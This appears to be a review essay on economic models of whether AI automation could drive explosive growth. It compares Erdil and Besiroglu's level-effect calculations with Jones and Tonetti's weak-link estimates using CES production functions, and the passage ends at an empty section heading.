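# Would AI automation bring explosive economic growth? The review literature and its parameter sensitivity analyses

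## What the reviews ask and the economics they use

In the economics of artificial intelligence, explosive growth means growth of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) above 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years, compared with 23 years at 3%. Since 2020, several economists and AI researchers have examined the argument that AI able to do most human work would cause such growth. They start from closely related equations, but their answers range from slightly faster growth over half a century to a runaway economy within a few years.

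Both sides can cite history. Jones (2026) stresses in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US growth has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, and computing did not change that. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but productivity has not risen in proportion. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a commentary on Jones's essay, someone who had known in 1970 how cheap computing would become might well have expected an unrecognisable economy.

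Over the longer record, growth has sped up. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) relied on data in which growth of gross world product first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the next took five hundred. A simple curve through those points reaches infinity in 2047. Nobody takes that as a forecast, but it makes 150 years of steady growth look like a short sample. Whether growth speeds up again depends on why it sped up before and why the acceleration stopped, which the reviews use growth theory to examine.

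### The main works

The first and widest survey was Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2020), which compared what existing economic models implied for growth, wages and labour's share of income. They attached no probabilities. In the original text, written partly for technical readers from outside economics, they emphasised the wide range of possible outcomes, in which AI might lower growth, raise it permanently or make it accelerate without limit. They were more definite in a shorter version in October 2023, writing that automating production "typically speeds up" growth. In the September 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek (2023) go further and conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. The *Annual Review of Economics* published the survey in 2026.

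Davidson wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, where a colleague, Ajeya Cotra, had estimated a high chance that AI would push world growth to 20–30% a year this century. Davidson asked the narrower question of whether economics gave strong grounds for dismissing that idea, and weighed historical trends, the main families of growth model and a long list of objections against one another. Davidson found explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain", and thought stagnation highly plausible too, since slower population growth means fewer new researchers.

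*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023; revised 2024) examines three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. Erdil and Besiroglu, who both worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to put numbers on each argument and judged how likely it was to settle the matter. They concluded that none of the nine objections decisively rules out explosive growth, and they put the odds of it this century at about even. Their main complaint is that so few of the objections come with numbers, since it is much harder to say at what rate land or energy will limit growth than to say that they will.

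In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate from US data how much past growth came from handing tasks to machines, then simulate future growth with a model based on those estimates. They conclude that automation will speed growth up, but remarkably slowly, because the tasks still done by people hold everything else back. The paper is a draft and its estimates have changed between versions, so any figure cited from it needs a date. The January 2026 version put income in 2060 at 19% above its old trend, while the March version puts it at 13% in the comparable case. In the fastest scenario, the March version shows growth approaching 10% by 2040, but by July Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) was citing 13%.

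The strongest recent result on the other side comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). It models an economy in which progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive, and derives the condition under which growth keeps accelerating. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research with only 5% automation elsewhere is enough to produce runaway growth within six years. Korinek co-wrote both this paper and the survey. He and Jones also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026), which describes modest, substantial and extreme paths to 2030. AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth on the modest path, so the two camps can share a model when they vary the assumptions openly.

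### Inputs, shares and returns to scale

A production function is a rule that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The simplest useful one has two inputs: labour (L), the work people do, and capital (K), the machines, buildings and software that earlier output paid for. Take

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

With 27 units of capital and 8 workers, output is 3 × 4 = 12. In a competitive market, a firm pays each worker roughly what one more worker would add to output, which here is 1 unit. Workers therefore receive 8 of the 12 units, and owners of capital receive the other 4. The labour share is two-thirds and the capital share is one-third, close to the long-run figures for rich countries.

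Doubling both inputs doubles output, to 24. Economists call this constant returns to scale, and they usually defend it with a replication argument, that a second identical factory with an identical workforce should produce as much as the first. Reaching 24 by adding only capital, with the same 8 workers, takes 216 units of capital, eight times the original stock, because each new machine has fewer workers to run it.

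An accumulable input, such as machinery, is one that people can increase by reinvesting output. Human labour is not accumulable, at least in modern economies. The returns to scale on accumulable inputs, d, are the percentage by which output rises when all such inputs rise by 1% and technology stays fixed. In the example, d is one-third. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, d would rise to 1.

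Technology, A, multiplies the whole expression. It differs from the other inputs because any number of factories can use the same design at once. Doubling capital and labour doubles output, and doubling A as well quadruples it, so output shows increasing returns once ideas count as an input. But new ideas get harder to find. The returns to research, r, measure this effect as the long-run percentage rise in productivity from a 1% rise in research input. If r is 0.3, permanently doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by 23%. Different papers write r as λ/φ, λ/β or λ/(1 − φ).

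### Tasks, and how well they replace one another

Automation happens task by task, so a model that includes only total labour and total capital is too coarse to describe it. Most of the later papers take a more detailed model from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017), a working paper that appeared as a book chapter in 2019. It treats production as a large collection of tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines, and AI as the latest step in a process of automation that began with the spinning jenny. The non-automated share, f, is the fraction of tasks that people must still do. When f falls, capital spreads over more tasks and the same workforce concentrates on fewer.

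What this does to output depends on how the tasks combine, and the standard tool is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how readily buyers switch. If the price of one input falls by 1% relative to another, the quantity they buy of it rises by σ% relative to the other. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero, since no discount on left shoes persuades anyone to buy extra ones. For two equally important tasks the function is

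Y = [½ X₁^ρ + ½ X₂^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Some papers report ρ instead of σ. A σ of 0.5 is a ρ of −1, and any σ below 1 gives a negative ρ. (At σ = 1 exactly the formula gives way to its limit, the multiplicative kind of function in the factory example, which economists call Cobb–Douglas.)

Suppose both tasks start at 1, so that output is 1. Machines then take over the first task and multiply it, while the second stays where it was. Output becomes:

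| σ | ρ | First task × 10 | First task × 100 | First task infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.16 | 10 | infinite |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.33 | 30.25 | infinite |

The row for σ = 0.5 is easy to check by hand because the formula reduces to 2 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂). As X₁ grows, 1/X₁ approaches zero and output approaches 2X₂, so even with infinite software, the other task limits output. When σ is above 1, output rises without bound as X₁ grows, even if X₂ stays fixed.

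Inputs are gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1. The difference determines how spending shifts when one input becomes more plentiful. At σ = 0.5, when the first task grows tenfold, its price falls so far that its share of spending drops from a half to 9%. At σ = 2, its share rises to 76%. Trammell and Korinek give food as an example of a complement, because people spent a smaller part of their income on it as it became plentiful. Factory goods could replace handmade ones, so their share of spending rose. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described what complementarity does to whole economies. Sectors that improve fast shrink as a share of the economy, slow ones such as live entertainment take up more of it, and overall growth moves towards the pace of the slow sectors. This is Baumol's cost disease, and Jones and Tonetti call the essential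 but slow-improving tasks behind it "weak links".

The table holds the second task fixed, as though the people who used to do the first task stopped working. If they moved to the second task and doubled the amount of it done, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would be 4 instead of 2. This movement of workers and other freed inputs is called reallocation, and papers differ on whether they allow for it.

This literature also uses two elasticities that are easy to confuse. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine and a person are perfect substitutes within any single task, but the tasks themselves are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. The elasticity between capital and labour across the whole economy depends on how many tasks machines can take over, and it is higher than 0.3 when firms are free to automate more. Trammell and Korinek mean this economy-wide elasticity when they ask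 what happens if AI makes capital a gross substitute for labour. Even if tasks are strong complements, capital could replace labour if machines became able to do every task.

When weak links limit output, a great deal of automation can happen without growth accelerating. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, forever. With σ at 0.5 and a fraction of 1%, growth in output per person settles at 2% a year, even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100%. Labour still earns about two-thirds of income in their example, because the few tasks left to people become so valuable. This may be a fair rough description of the twentieth century, but it requires automation to be the only form of technical progress. If the machines themselves also improve, growth in general no longer stays steady.

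### Why labour is special

Labour earns most of the income in a modern economy, so doubling it would matter, but people can't double it by saving more. Natural resources are also hard to accumulate, but Trammell and Korinek put the resources' share of income below 5%. If capital and labour are gross complements, as the estimates they cite suggest for today's economy, adding machines for a fixed population eventually stops raising output. Rich countries have kept growing because technology has made each worker about 2% more effective each year.

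Labour was accumulable for most of history. In the account Davidson favours, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again, so growth sped up. This feedback ended around 1880, when families in the richest countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier, and extra output no longer produced extra workers. Capital and technology alone did not have increasing returns, so growth levelled off. AI that can stand in for workers would restore the feedback, because extra output could build more data centres and robots to do the work. The argument's main attraction is that it explains both the acceleration and the 150 years of steady growth that followed. It assumes, however, that the number of people and the stock of ideas drove growth. Economists who give more weight to institutions have reason to doubt that more workers of any kind would be enough. Erdil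 and Besiroglu accept this reservation but do not think it defeats the argument.

### Bigger, faster, or ever faster

A level effect is a one-time rise in output, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. Suppose an economy is growing at 2% a year and AI has a single level effect, making it 50% richer than it would have been. If the gain arrives over ten years, growth is 6.2% a year for that decade and then returns to 2%. If it all arrives in one year, growth that year is 53%. A level effect can therefore look explosive while it lasts, and one of Erdil and Besiroglu's three arguments for explosive growth describes an effect of this kind. But keeping growth at 30% for ten years would take a level effect that makes output about eleven times what it would have been on the 2% trend.

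The word "explosive" has two meanings in these papers. Davidson's 2021 report and Erdil and Besiroglu use it for growth that meets the 30% threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu also require output to exceed 130% of its highest previous annual value, so that recovery from a disaster does not count. Theorists more often mean a growth rate that keeps rising, which Aghion and colleagues split into two types. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date in the equations, as happens under hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate climbs with the level of output. Type II cannot literally occur in a physical world, but an economy might follow such a path for a while, until land, energy or something else runs short.

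In their chapter, automating every task in goods production gives Type I if technology keeps improving, and automating every task in research gives Type II. Even partial automation can cause an explosion when σ equals 1. For example, if half the tasks in each sector are automated and existing ideas help moderately in finding new ones, output runs to infinity when a 1% rise in the stock of ideas raises output by more than 0.5%. The same economy does not explode if σ is below 1.

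An economy can pass the 30% test even if its growth rate does not keep rising, as in Robin Hanson's early model. *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998), a mailing-list post, announced a draft in which growth rose "by an order of magnitude or more". *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 2001) gives a numerical example. Human labour starts with 25% of output, ordinary computers with 2% and all other capital with 50%. Hanson keeps the sum of these shares below one to rule out runaway growth. Computer prices halve every two years, and world output grows at 4.3% a year. Once computers can do human jobs, labour's 25% share shifts from a population growing at 1.5% a year to these increasingly cheap machines. Growth then jumps to 45% a year and stays there, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

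Hanson also tried leaving a 5% share to jobs that only people can do. The doubling time lengthened to 27 months, which still means growth of about 31% on the same measure. The slowdown is mild because the model uses a Cobb–Douglas function, where σ is 1 and a scarce input slows growth without stopping it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, where σ is 0.3, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve if they permanently keep 5% of tasks. These two treatments of the 5% illustrate much of the disagreement between the reviews.

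Growth can also accelerate forever but take centuries to look unusual. If growth starts at 2% and its rate rises by about a quarter with every tenfold increase in output, growth is hyperbolic, a Type II explosion. Output reaches infinity in the equation after 500 years, but growth first passes 30% in year 467. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two calibrations, full automation also ends in infinite income, but growth in 2075 is still only about 2.5%. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use "explosive" to mean that growth accelerates, so their condition for explosive growth does not by itself determine when growth will reach 30%.

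The calculations in these works come down to a handful of quantities:

- σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which ranges from 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's baseline to 1 in Hanson's model
- f, the share of tasks that stays with people, together with how far freed workers can move into those tasks
- the cost of a machine that does one worker's job, and the share of output that goes into building more of them
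- d and r, the returns to accumulable inputs and to research
- the speed at which automation spreads from task to task

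## How much output rises when most tasks are automated

Two of these quantities, σ and f, are enough to calculate how much richer an economy would become if machines took over most tasks but not all. Erdil and Besiroglu do this in the last of their three arguments for explosive growth. The other two require AI that can replace human labour in general. This one allows some essential work to remain with people permanently, and it treats automation as a level effect.

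### Deriving the gain

The model economy has a continuum of tasks, meaning a vast number of small, equally important ones, indexed by i from 0 to 1. They combine through a CES function with σ below 1:

Y = A × [∫ Xᵢ^ρ di]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Xᵢ is the input to task i. Erdil and Besiroglu deliberately leave the type of input open, but it is easiest to think of it as hours of work. The economy has a fixed total input, I, to divide among the tasks.

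Before automation, output is highest when hours are divided equally among the tasks. Because the tasks are complements, taking an hour from one task would then lower output by more than adding it to another would raise it. With equal inputs, every Xᵢ equals I, and output is A × I.

Suppose machines take over all but a share f of the tasks, and the input to the automated tasks becomes unlimited. Since ρ is negative, Xᵢ^ρ shrinks to zero as Xᵢ grows, so the automated tasks drop out of the sum. They remain essential, but they no longer limit output. If the people in the remaining tasks work exactly as before, the sum is f × I^ρ, and output has risen by a factor of f^(1/ρ).

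That leaves idle everyone who used to do the automated tasks. When they move to the remaining ones, each of those tasks receives I/f instead of I, which multiplies output by a further 1/f. The whole gain is

f^(1/ρ) × 1/f = f^((1−ρ)/ρ) = (1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

If f = 10% and σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1. Unlimited machine input then makes output ten times as large, and reallocation multiplies it by ten again, for a hundredfold gain.

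The same factor multiplies the effective amount of labour in the earlier chapter by Aghion and colleagues. But they keep the stock of machines finite, so automation also leaves fewer machines for each automated task.

Erdil and Besiroglu tabulate the gain for three values of f and three of ρ. The columns below for σ = 0.5 and σ = 0 come from the same formula.

| Share of tasks left to people (f) | σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | σ = 0.5 (ρ = −1) | σ = 0.33 (ρ = −2) | σ = 0 (no substitution) |
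|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4 × 10^7 | 3.6 × 10^4 | 400 | 89 | 20 |
| 10% | 10^6 | 3.2 × 10^3 | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| 25% | 4.1 × 10^3 | 128 | 16 | 8 | 4 |

The gains vary enormously, almost entirely because of σ. The exponent 1/(1−σ) is 6 in the first column, 1.5 at σ = 0.33 and 1 at σ = 0. It can't go below 1, so output always rises by a factor of at least 1/f. The last column, where σ = 0, is the left-and-right-shoes economy, in which the scarcest task limits output. If people keep a quarter of the tasks and the whole workforce moves into them, those tasks get four times as much labour and output quadruples, even though no amount of one task can make up for a shortage of another.

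In the pessimistic cases, most of the gain comes from people changing jobs. At f = 25% and σ = 0.33, unlimited machine input alone only doubles output, and people changing jobs multiplies that by four. With no substitution at all, the whole gain comes from people changing jobs.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a later and much larger simulation model of AI automation, lets users choose between two extreme assumptions about workers. By default, workers move freely to the tasks that remain. Under the alternative, each worker has the skills for only one task and cannot switch when it is automated. Epoch AI regards the first assumption as relatively aggressive and the second as extremely conservative. In an example from the documentation without reallocation, unlimited input on a third of the tasks at ρ = −0.5 multiplies output by 2.25. If the displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks, the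 multiple would be about 3.4.

### From gains to growth rates

The growth rate that a gain in output implies depends on how long the gain takes. The next table shows the average annual growth when several of the gains are spread evenly over time. The last column gives the longest period over which each gain would still average 30% growth a year.

| Rise in output | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years | Longest period averaging 30% |
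|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 15% | 7% | 4% | 5.3 years |
| 8-fold | 23% | 11% | 5% | 7.9 years |
| 32-fold | 41% | 19% | 9% | 13.2 years |
| 100-fold | 58% | 26% | 12% | 17.6 years |
| 3,200-fold | 124% | 50% | 22% | 30.7 years |

The permitted time rises only with the logarithm of the gain. A 3,200-fold gain in output is 400 times as large as an eightfold gain, but its permitted time is less than four times as long. The huge differences between the columns of the first table therefore matter less for growth than they seem to, and a few years' delay can matter more than a large change in σ.

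From these figures Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth remains possible if AI automates 90% of tasks in under ten years, even at σ = 0.33. The arithmetic supports this with some margin, but there is no margin if AI automates only 75% of tasks. They round the eightfold gain in that case up to about an order of magnitude and call it sufficient if it arrives in less than a decade. Over a full ten years, however, it averages 23% a year, which falls short of explosive growth. To be sufficient, the gain has to arrive within about eight years, or eight and a half if the economy also keeps growing at its old 2%.

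Their definition is more lenient than an average, because a single year of growth above 30% satisfies it. Growth would accelerate even if automation proceeded at a steady pace, because automating the last tasks raises output the most. Suppose machines take over 7.5% of all tasks every year for ten years, leaving 25% unautomated, with σ at 0.33 and unlimited input on each task once a machine takes it over. Growth is then 12% in the first year and 48% in the last, and exceeds 30% only in the final two years. If the same process takes twenty years, growth peaks at 23%.

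Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that output could grow about a hundredfold before land or energy became a hard limit, even with no improvement in efficiency. They say this would permit explosive growth if the transition took twenty years or less. Over twenty years, growth would average 26% a year, slightly below the 30% threshold, though an uneven path could pass 30% for part of the time. They also grant that a 10,000-fold rise over 80 years, or 12% a year, would not be explosive.

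### When machine input is limited

Unlimited input is a convenient assumption, but nothing is unlimited in a real economy. Suppose instead that an hour of input on an automated task accomplishes m times what it did before. The cost of the automated tasks falls to 1/m of its old level. With σ below 1, the economy uses that saving partly to do more of those tasks and partly to move input into the ones that have not improved. When it divides its input in the best way, output rises by a factor of

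(f + (1−f) × m^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5 and m = 100, m^(σ−1) is one-tenth. With f = 10%, the bracket is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, and the gain is 1/0.19², or about 28. The formula above promised 100. The same calculation for other values, still with f = 10%, gives:

| σ | m = 10 | m = 100 | m = 1,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 6 | 19 | 28 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 28 | 61 | 100 |
| 0.71 | 7 | 43 | 185 | 3,200 |
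| 0.83 | 8 | 52 | 309 | 1,000,000 |

When machines are ten times as productive, σ hardly matters, and output rises by a factor of between six and eight in every row. σ matters a lot only when machines are so productive that the automated tasks cost almost nothing. Reaching half of the gain from unlimited productivity takes machines about 60 times as productive at σ = 0.33, about 470 times at σ = 0.5, and about 160 billion times at σ = 0.83, so the million-fold entry should not be read as a forecast. The 32-fold entry depends much less on extreme productivity, since machines a thousand times as productive already deliver most of it.

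The gains tail off because each further improvement in the machines applies to a smaller share of spending. At σ = 0.5, the tasks left to people start at 10% of spending. Their share rises to 26% when machines are ten times as productive, 53% at a hundred times and 78% at a thousand.

Erdil and Besiroglu list this problem as the first of three caveats to their argument. They defend the approximation where tasks are strong complements, but warn that it overstates the rise in output when ρ and f are close to zero. If AI only ever added nine times the existing input on any task, output could rise tenfold at most, even with every task automated. They also estimate that all the computing hardware in the world when they wrote could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers. If so, human-level software would not come close to raising input on the automated tasks until manufacturers had built many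 more chips or made them more efficient.

In *GATE*, the input to an automated task is the number of people doing it plus the number of "digital workers", AI systems that each do one person's work. The model starts with a human labour force of 3.6 billion, so 100 million digital workers would increase the total by less than 3%.

Suppose machines can do 90% of tasks. As long as there are fewer than nine digital workers per person, the economy can still give every task the same amount of labour. People do the tasks that machines can't, and some still do tasks that machines could do. No task is a bottleneck yet, so doubling the workforce doubles the work done, whatever the value of σ. At nine digital workers per person, or about 32 billion in total, the amount of work done has risen tenfold, which equals the 1/f floor in the first table. Reaching that floor therefore takes a very large but finite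 number of machines.

Beyond that point every person is already doing something that machines cannot, and σ starts to matter. At σ = 0.5, a fiftyfold gain, half of the theoretical hundredfold, takes 81 digital workers per person, or roughly 290 billion. Aghion and colleagues give the general condition behind this in a footnote. In their model people cannot help with an automated task, and automating one more task raises output only if there is more capital on each automated task than labour on each remaining one. When there are few machines and many people, automating another task would spread scarce equipment over more work and free labour that was already plentiful.

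The need to build factories and equipment adds a further delay. *GATE* combines the work done by people and machines with ordinary physical capital. By default, a 1% rise in the amount of work raises output by only 0.65% if the capital stock stays fixed. A hundredfold rise in work would then raise output about twentyfold, and a 32-fold rise would raise it about ninefold. The rest of the gain would come only after investors had built the premises and equipment to match. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula doesn't include capital separately, so it gives the full gain at once.

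Very fast growth may be possible even with limited machine input. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in GATE's default simulation can exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated, and that reaching 30% a year requires automating about 50–70% of tasks. Near full automation, growth is still explosive even when they switch off reallocation and discourage investment. But unlike the level-effect calculation, their simulations keep reinvesting output in more machines. They also consider the default timing, with growth of 23% in 2027, far too aggressive.

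The second caveat concerns f. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that they have no good information about which values are plausible. They suggest that even if AI could technically do everything, f could stand for the tasks on which running an AI costs at least as much as employing a person. The argument does not show that such tasks make up less than 25% of the total. Their estimates of computing costs suggest a small share, but those estimates also support their other arguments for explosive growth. The level-effect argument was meant as a fallback in case the others failed. If they failed because digital workers turned out to be expensive, f would probably be large and machine input modest as well.

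Their last caveat is that a gain of any size can be spread over enough years to keep growth below 30%. They call the argument a worst case, consider it shakier than their other two, and advise against relying on it heavily if those fail. Their caution seems right for the large entries in their table. The small entries need far fewer assumptions, but growth would reach 30% only if the whole change happened within about a decade.

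### Goods that people want people to make

Erdil and Besiroglu use the same formula to answer an objection about consumers' tastes. Computers play chess better than any human, but top players still earn money from tournaments because audiences want to watch people. Customers may also prefer people for therapy, teaching and other services with personal or symbolic value. If so, people would keep doing some work no matter how capable AI became, and the scarcity of that work could hold back the whole economy.

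To test this, they replace the tasks in the production function with consumer goods. Utility, U, meaning how well off the typical consumer is, depends on the quantity cᵢ of each good:

U = [∫ cᵢ^ρ di]^(1/ρ), with ρ below 0

A share f of goods counts toward utility only if people make them. If all goods start in equal quantities and the supply of the others becomes unlimited, utility rises by a factor of at least f^(1/ρ), which is the gain without reallocation. If the people who made the other goods can switch to making these without becoming less productive, the gain is again f^((1−ρ)/ρ).

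Utility is not GDP, so the argument needs another step. Statisticians calculate real growth by averaging the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. In a competitive market, the price of a good is proportional to the utility that one more unit of it would add. For this utility function, spending on good i is then proportional to cᵢ^ρ, and real growth becomes

∫ cᵢ^(ρ−1) dcᵢ di / ∫ cᵢ^ρ di = dU/U

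The right-hand side is the growth rate of utility, so GDP and utility grow at the same rate. In this model, a cheap, abundant good loses weight in GDP only to the extent that consumers no longer value having more of it.

The result depends on homothetic preferences, which means that a person who becomes richer while prices stay the same buys more of everything in the same proportions. Trammell, writing separately from Korinek, notes that measured real consumption behaves well only when everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic. If people instead spent a rising share of their income on live music or private tutors, the human-made share of what they wanted would grow with their income, so f would not be a fixed number, and GDP need not track their utility.

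For their own estimate, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that people would insist on human work for 5–10% of current tasks, and they take σ = 0.7 as a realistic elasticity in the utility function. The formula then gives a rise in GDP of roughly 2,200 to 22,000 times. They believe that growth since the Industrial Revolution was of similar size and owed a good deal to automation. They argue that anyone who had relied on the objection about people's taste for human work in the past would have made poor predictions.

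The historical comparison is weaker than the paper suggests. World output has risen roughly a hundredfold since the early Industrial Revolution, not thousands of times, and that took more than two centuries, at an average of about 2% a year. The estimate also depends heavily on unlimited input. At f = 10% and σ = 0.7, output rises a thousandfold only when the automated goods have become about 140,000 times cheaper to make. If they become a thousand times cheaper, output rises about 170-fold. That is still enough for explosive growth if it happens within twenty years or so, and the objection about taste remains weak at these values, though less weak than the paper's figure suggests.

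They also give two replies that do not depend on σ. First, if AI systems could own property and buy things, their preferences would also influence prices, and they might not care whether a person had done the work. Second, even if human tastes held GDP back, energy use, chip production or military strength could still grow explosively, and for many purposes that would matter more than GDP.

### When people keep a quarter of the tasks

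Erdil and Besiroglu use the combination of f = 25% and σ = 1/3 twice and draw different conclusions from it. In their discussion of taste, it is the pessimistic case. They calculate the eightfold gain, say that it would produce explosive growth if it arrived in less than a decade, and judge both values unreasonable anyway.

They had used the same pair of values earlier, when asking whether growth might stall because developers could not make AI systems reliable enough to trust. An AI system that invents references needs someone to check its work, and people who fear what an independent system might do could keep the important decisions for themselves. Either problem would have an effect similar to a higher f. They write that if such problems left 25% of tasks unautomated at σ ≈ 1/3, it is "quite plausible that this argument blocks explosive growth". They still consider both values unfavourable,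 but say that poor reliability makes 25% less implausible than it might seem.

Both conclusions can hold, because an eightfold gain is close to the dividing line. Growth averages 41% a year if the change takes six years, which is clearly explosive, but 15% if it takes fifteen. There is reason to expect different speeds in the two cases, because a preference for human teachers does not slow the automation of warehouses, while unreliable AI could slow automation almost everywhere. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves mention long delays in research before the share of human tasks came down.

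Small departures from the ideal case greatly reduce how long automation can take if growth is to be explosive. In the ideal case, output rises eightfold and automation can take about eight years. If machines are ten times as productive as people, instead of providing unlimited input, output rises by a factor of 3.8 and the limit falls to about five years. With unlimited input but no reallocation, output only doubles and the limit is less than three years.

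## Why the weak-link calculation gives much smaller gains

Jones and Tonetti use the same kind of production function as Erdil and Besiroglu, with σ below 1, and also let machines become infinitely productive at a fixed set of tasks. But in their main example, automating all cognitive work makes the economy only 18% richer, while Erdil and Besiroglu's formula readily gives a hundredfold gain. Both results are valid, but they rest on different assumptions. The choice of assumptions matters because an 18% gain could not meet the 30% threshold even if it arrived in a single year.

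### Deriving the gain from cost shares

The exercise is a warm-up for Jones and Tonetti's full simulation. They sort all tasks into those that machines will do infinitely well and those that stay exactly as they are. If X₁ is the amount of the first group and X₂ the amount of the second, with weights a₁ and a₂, output is given by

Y^ρ = a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In a competitive market, spending on each group is proportional to its term in this sum, as it was for the consumer goods in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. The first group's share of all spending is therefore

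s = a₁X₁^ρ / Y^ρ

Now let X₁ grow without limit. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's derivation, the automated term drops out, which leaves 1 − s of the original sum. Output is that sum raised to the power 1/ρ, so it rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(1/ρ) = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Earlier papers stated similar results in terms of the fraction of tasks automated, which nobody can observe directly. Jones and Tonetti's version uses only the share of spending, s, which statisticians already measure. When s is small, the percentage gain is roughly σ/(1−σ) times s. At σ = 0.5 that multiplier is 1, so the gain roughly equals the share. Jones applied this rule in May 2026 when he told Stanford business school alumni that software is 2% of GDP, so infinite software would make us 2% richer.

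| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.7% | +14% |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% |
| 0.75 | +6% | 3.4-fold |

The formula gives a 19% gain from automating cognitive work at σ = 0.3, although the March draft has 18%. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at one-third of GDP by assuming that half of labour's share, which is about two-thirds, pays for work a remote employee could do at a computer. Taylor (2026), who writes the Conversable Economist blog, describes the 19% in Jones's essay as the gain from replacing 50% of economic inputs, but it is the gain from automating half of labour. Automating half of all inputs would give 35% at this σ.

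The software figure is based on the publishing industries' share of GDP, which was less than 1.7% in 2021. That share excludes programmers at banks and carmakers, but doubling it would only roughly double a very small gain.

The choice of σ matters more, and the value used has fallen. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a set of slides for a January talk, used a baseline of 0.5. The March draft uses 0.3, and by July Bayesian Investor was citing 0.2. The calculated gain from automating cognitive work is 50% when σ is 0.5, 19% when it is 0.3 and 11% when it is 0.2.

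### From a hundredfold gain to 19%

Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold gain comes from automating 90% of tasks at σ = 0.5 and assuming that everyone who did those tasks moves to the remaining ones. Their formula uses the share of tasks not automated, f, while Jones and Tonetti's uses the automated tasks' share of spending, s. If every task initially costs the same, f = 1 − s. The formulas then differ only in the exponent, which is 1/(1−σ) with reallocation and σ/(1−σ) without it. The exponents differ by 1, so reallocation multiplies the gain by another 1/(1−s).

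Changing three assumptions in turn accounts for the difference between the two results. If displaced workers stay idle, the gain falls from hundredfold to tenfold. Then lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces it to 2.7-fold. Finally, automating a third of the economy instead of 90% reduces it to 1.19-fold.

The next table shows the results of applying the two published formulas to other cases. Neither paper presents these figures side by side.

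| Share of spending automated | σ = 0.3, freed inputs idle | σ = 0.3, freed inputs move | σ = 0.5, freed inputs idle | σ = 0.5, freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One-third | 1.19 | 1.78 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 85% | 2.3 | 15 | 6.7 | 44 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

Reallocating workers matters more as machines take over more of the work. It multiplies output by 1.5 when machines do a third of the work and by 20 when they do 95%. Jones's slides include the remark that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong "can have modest effects". If the links are equally important and σ is 0.3, output rises 2.3-fold when the freed workers stay idle, which might count as modest, but 15-fold when they move to the three remaining links.

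In the two σ = 0.3 columns, reallocation affects whether growth could be explosive only when automation is extensive. If a third of the economy were automated, growth would average 30% a year only if the whole change took about two years, even with reallocation. If 95% were automated, the change could take 16 years with reallocation, or about five without, and growth would still average 30%.

*Consequences of automating remote work* (Barnett 2025), published in Epoch AI's newsletter, falls between the two extremes on reallocation. Barnett used the language model GPT-4o to sort the tasks in a US government database of occupations and found that 34% could be done remotely. That is almost the same part of the economy as Jones and Tonetti's cognitive work, but GDP roughly doubles in Barnett's pessimistic case because σ is 0.5 and half of the displaced workers find other work. The formulas above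 give a GDP 1.9 times as large under those assumptions, and 1.5 times as large if σ is 0.3. Even Barnett's doubling would mean growth of only about 7% a year if it took a decade.

### Reallocation elsewhere in the same paper

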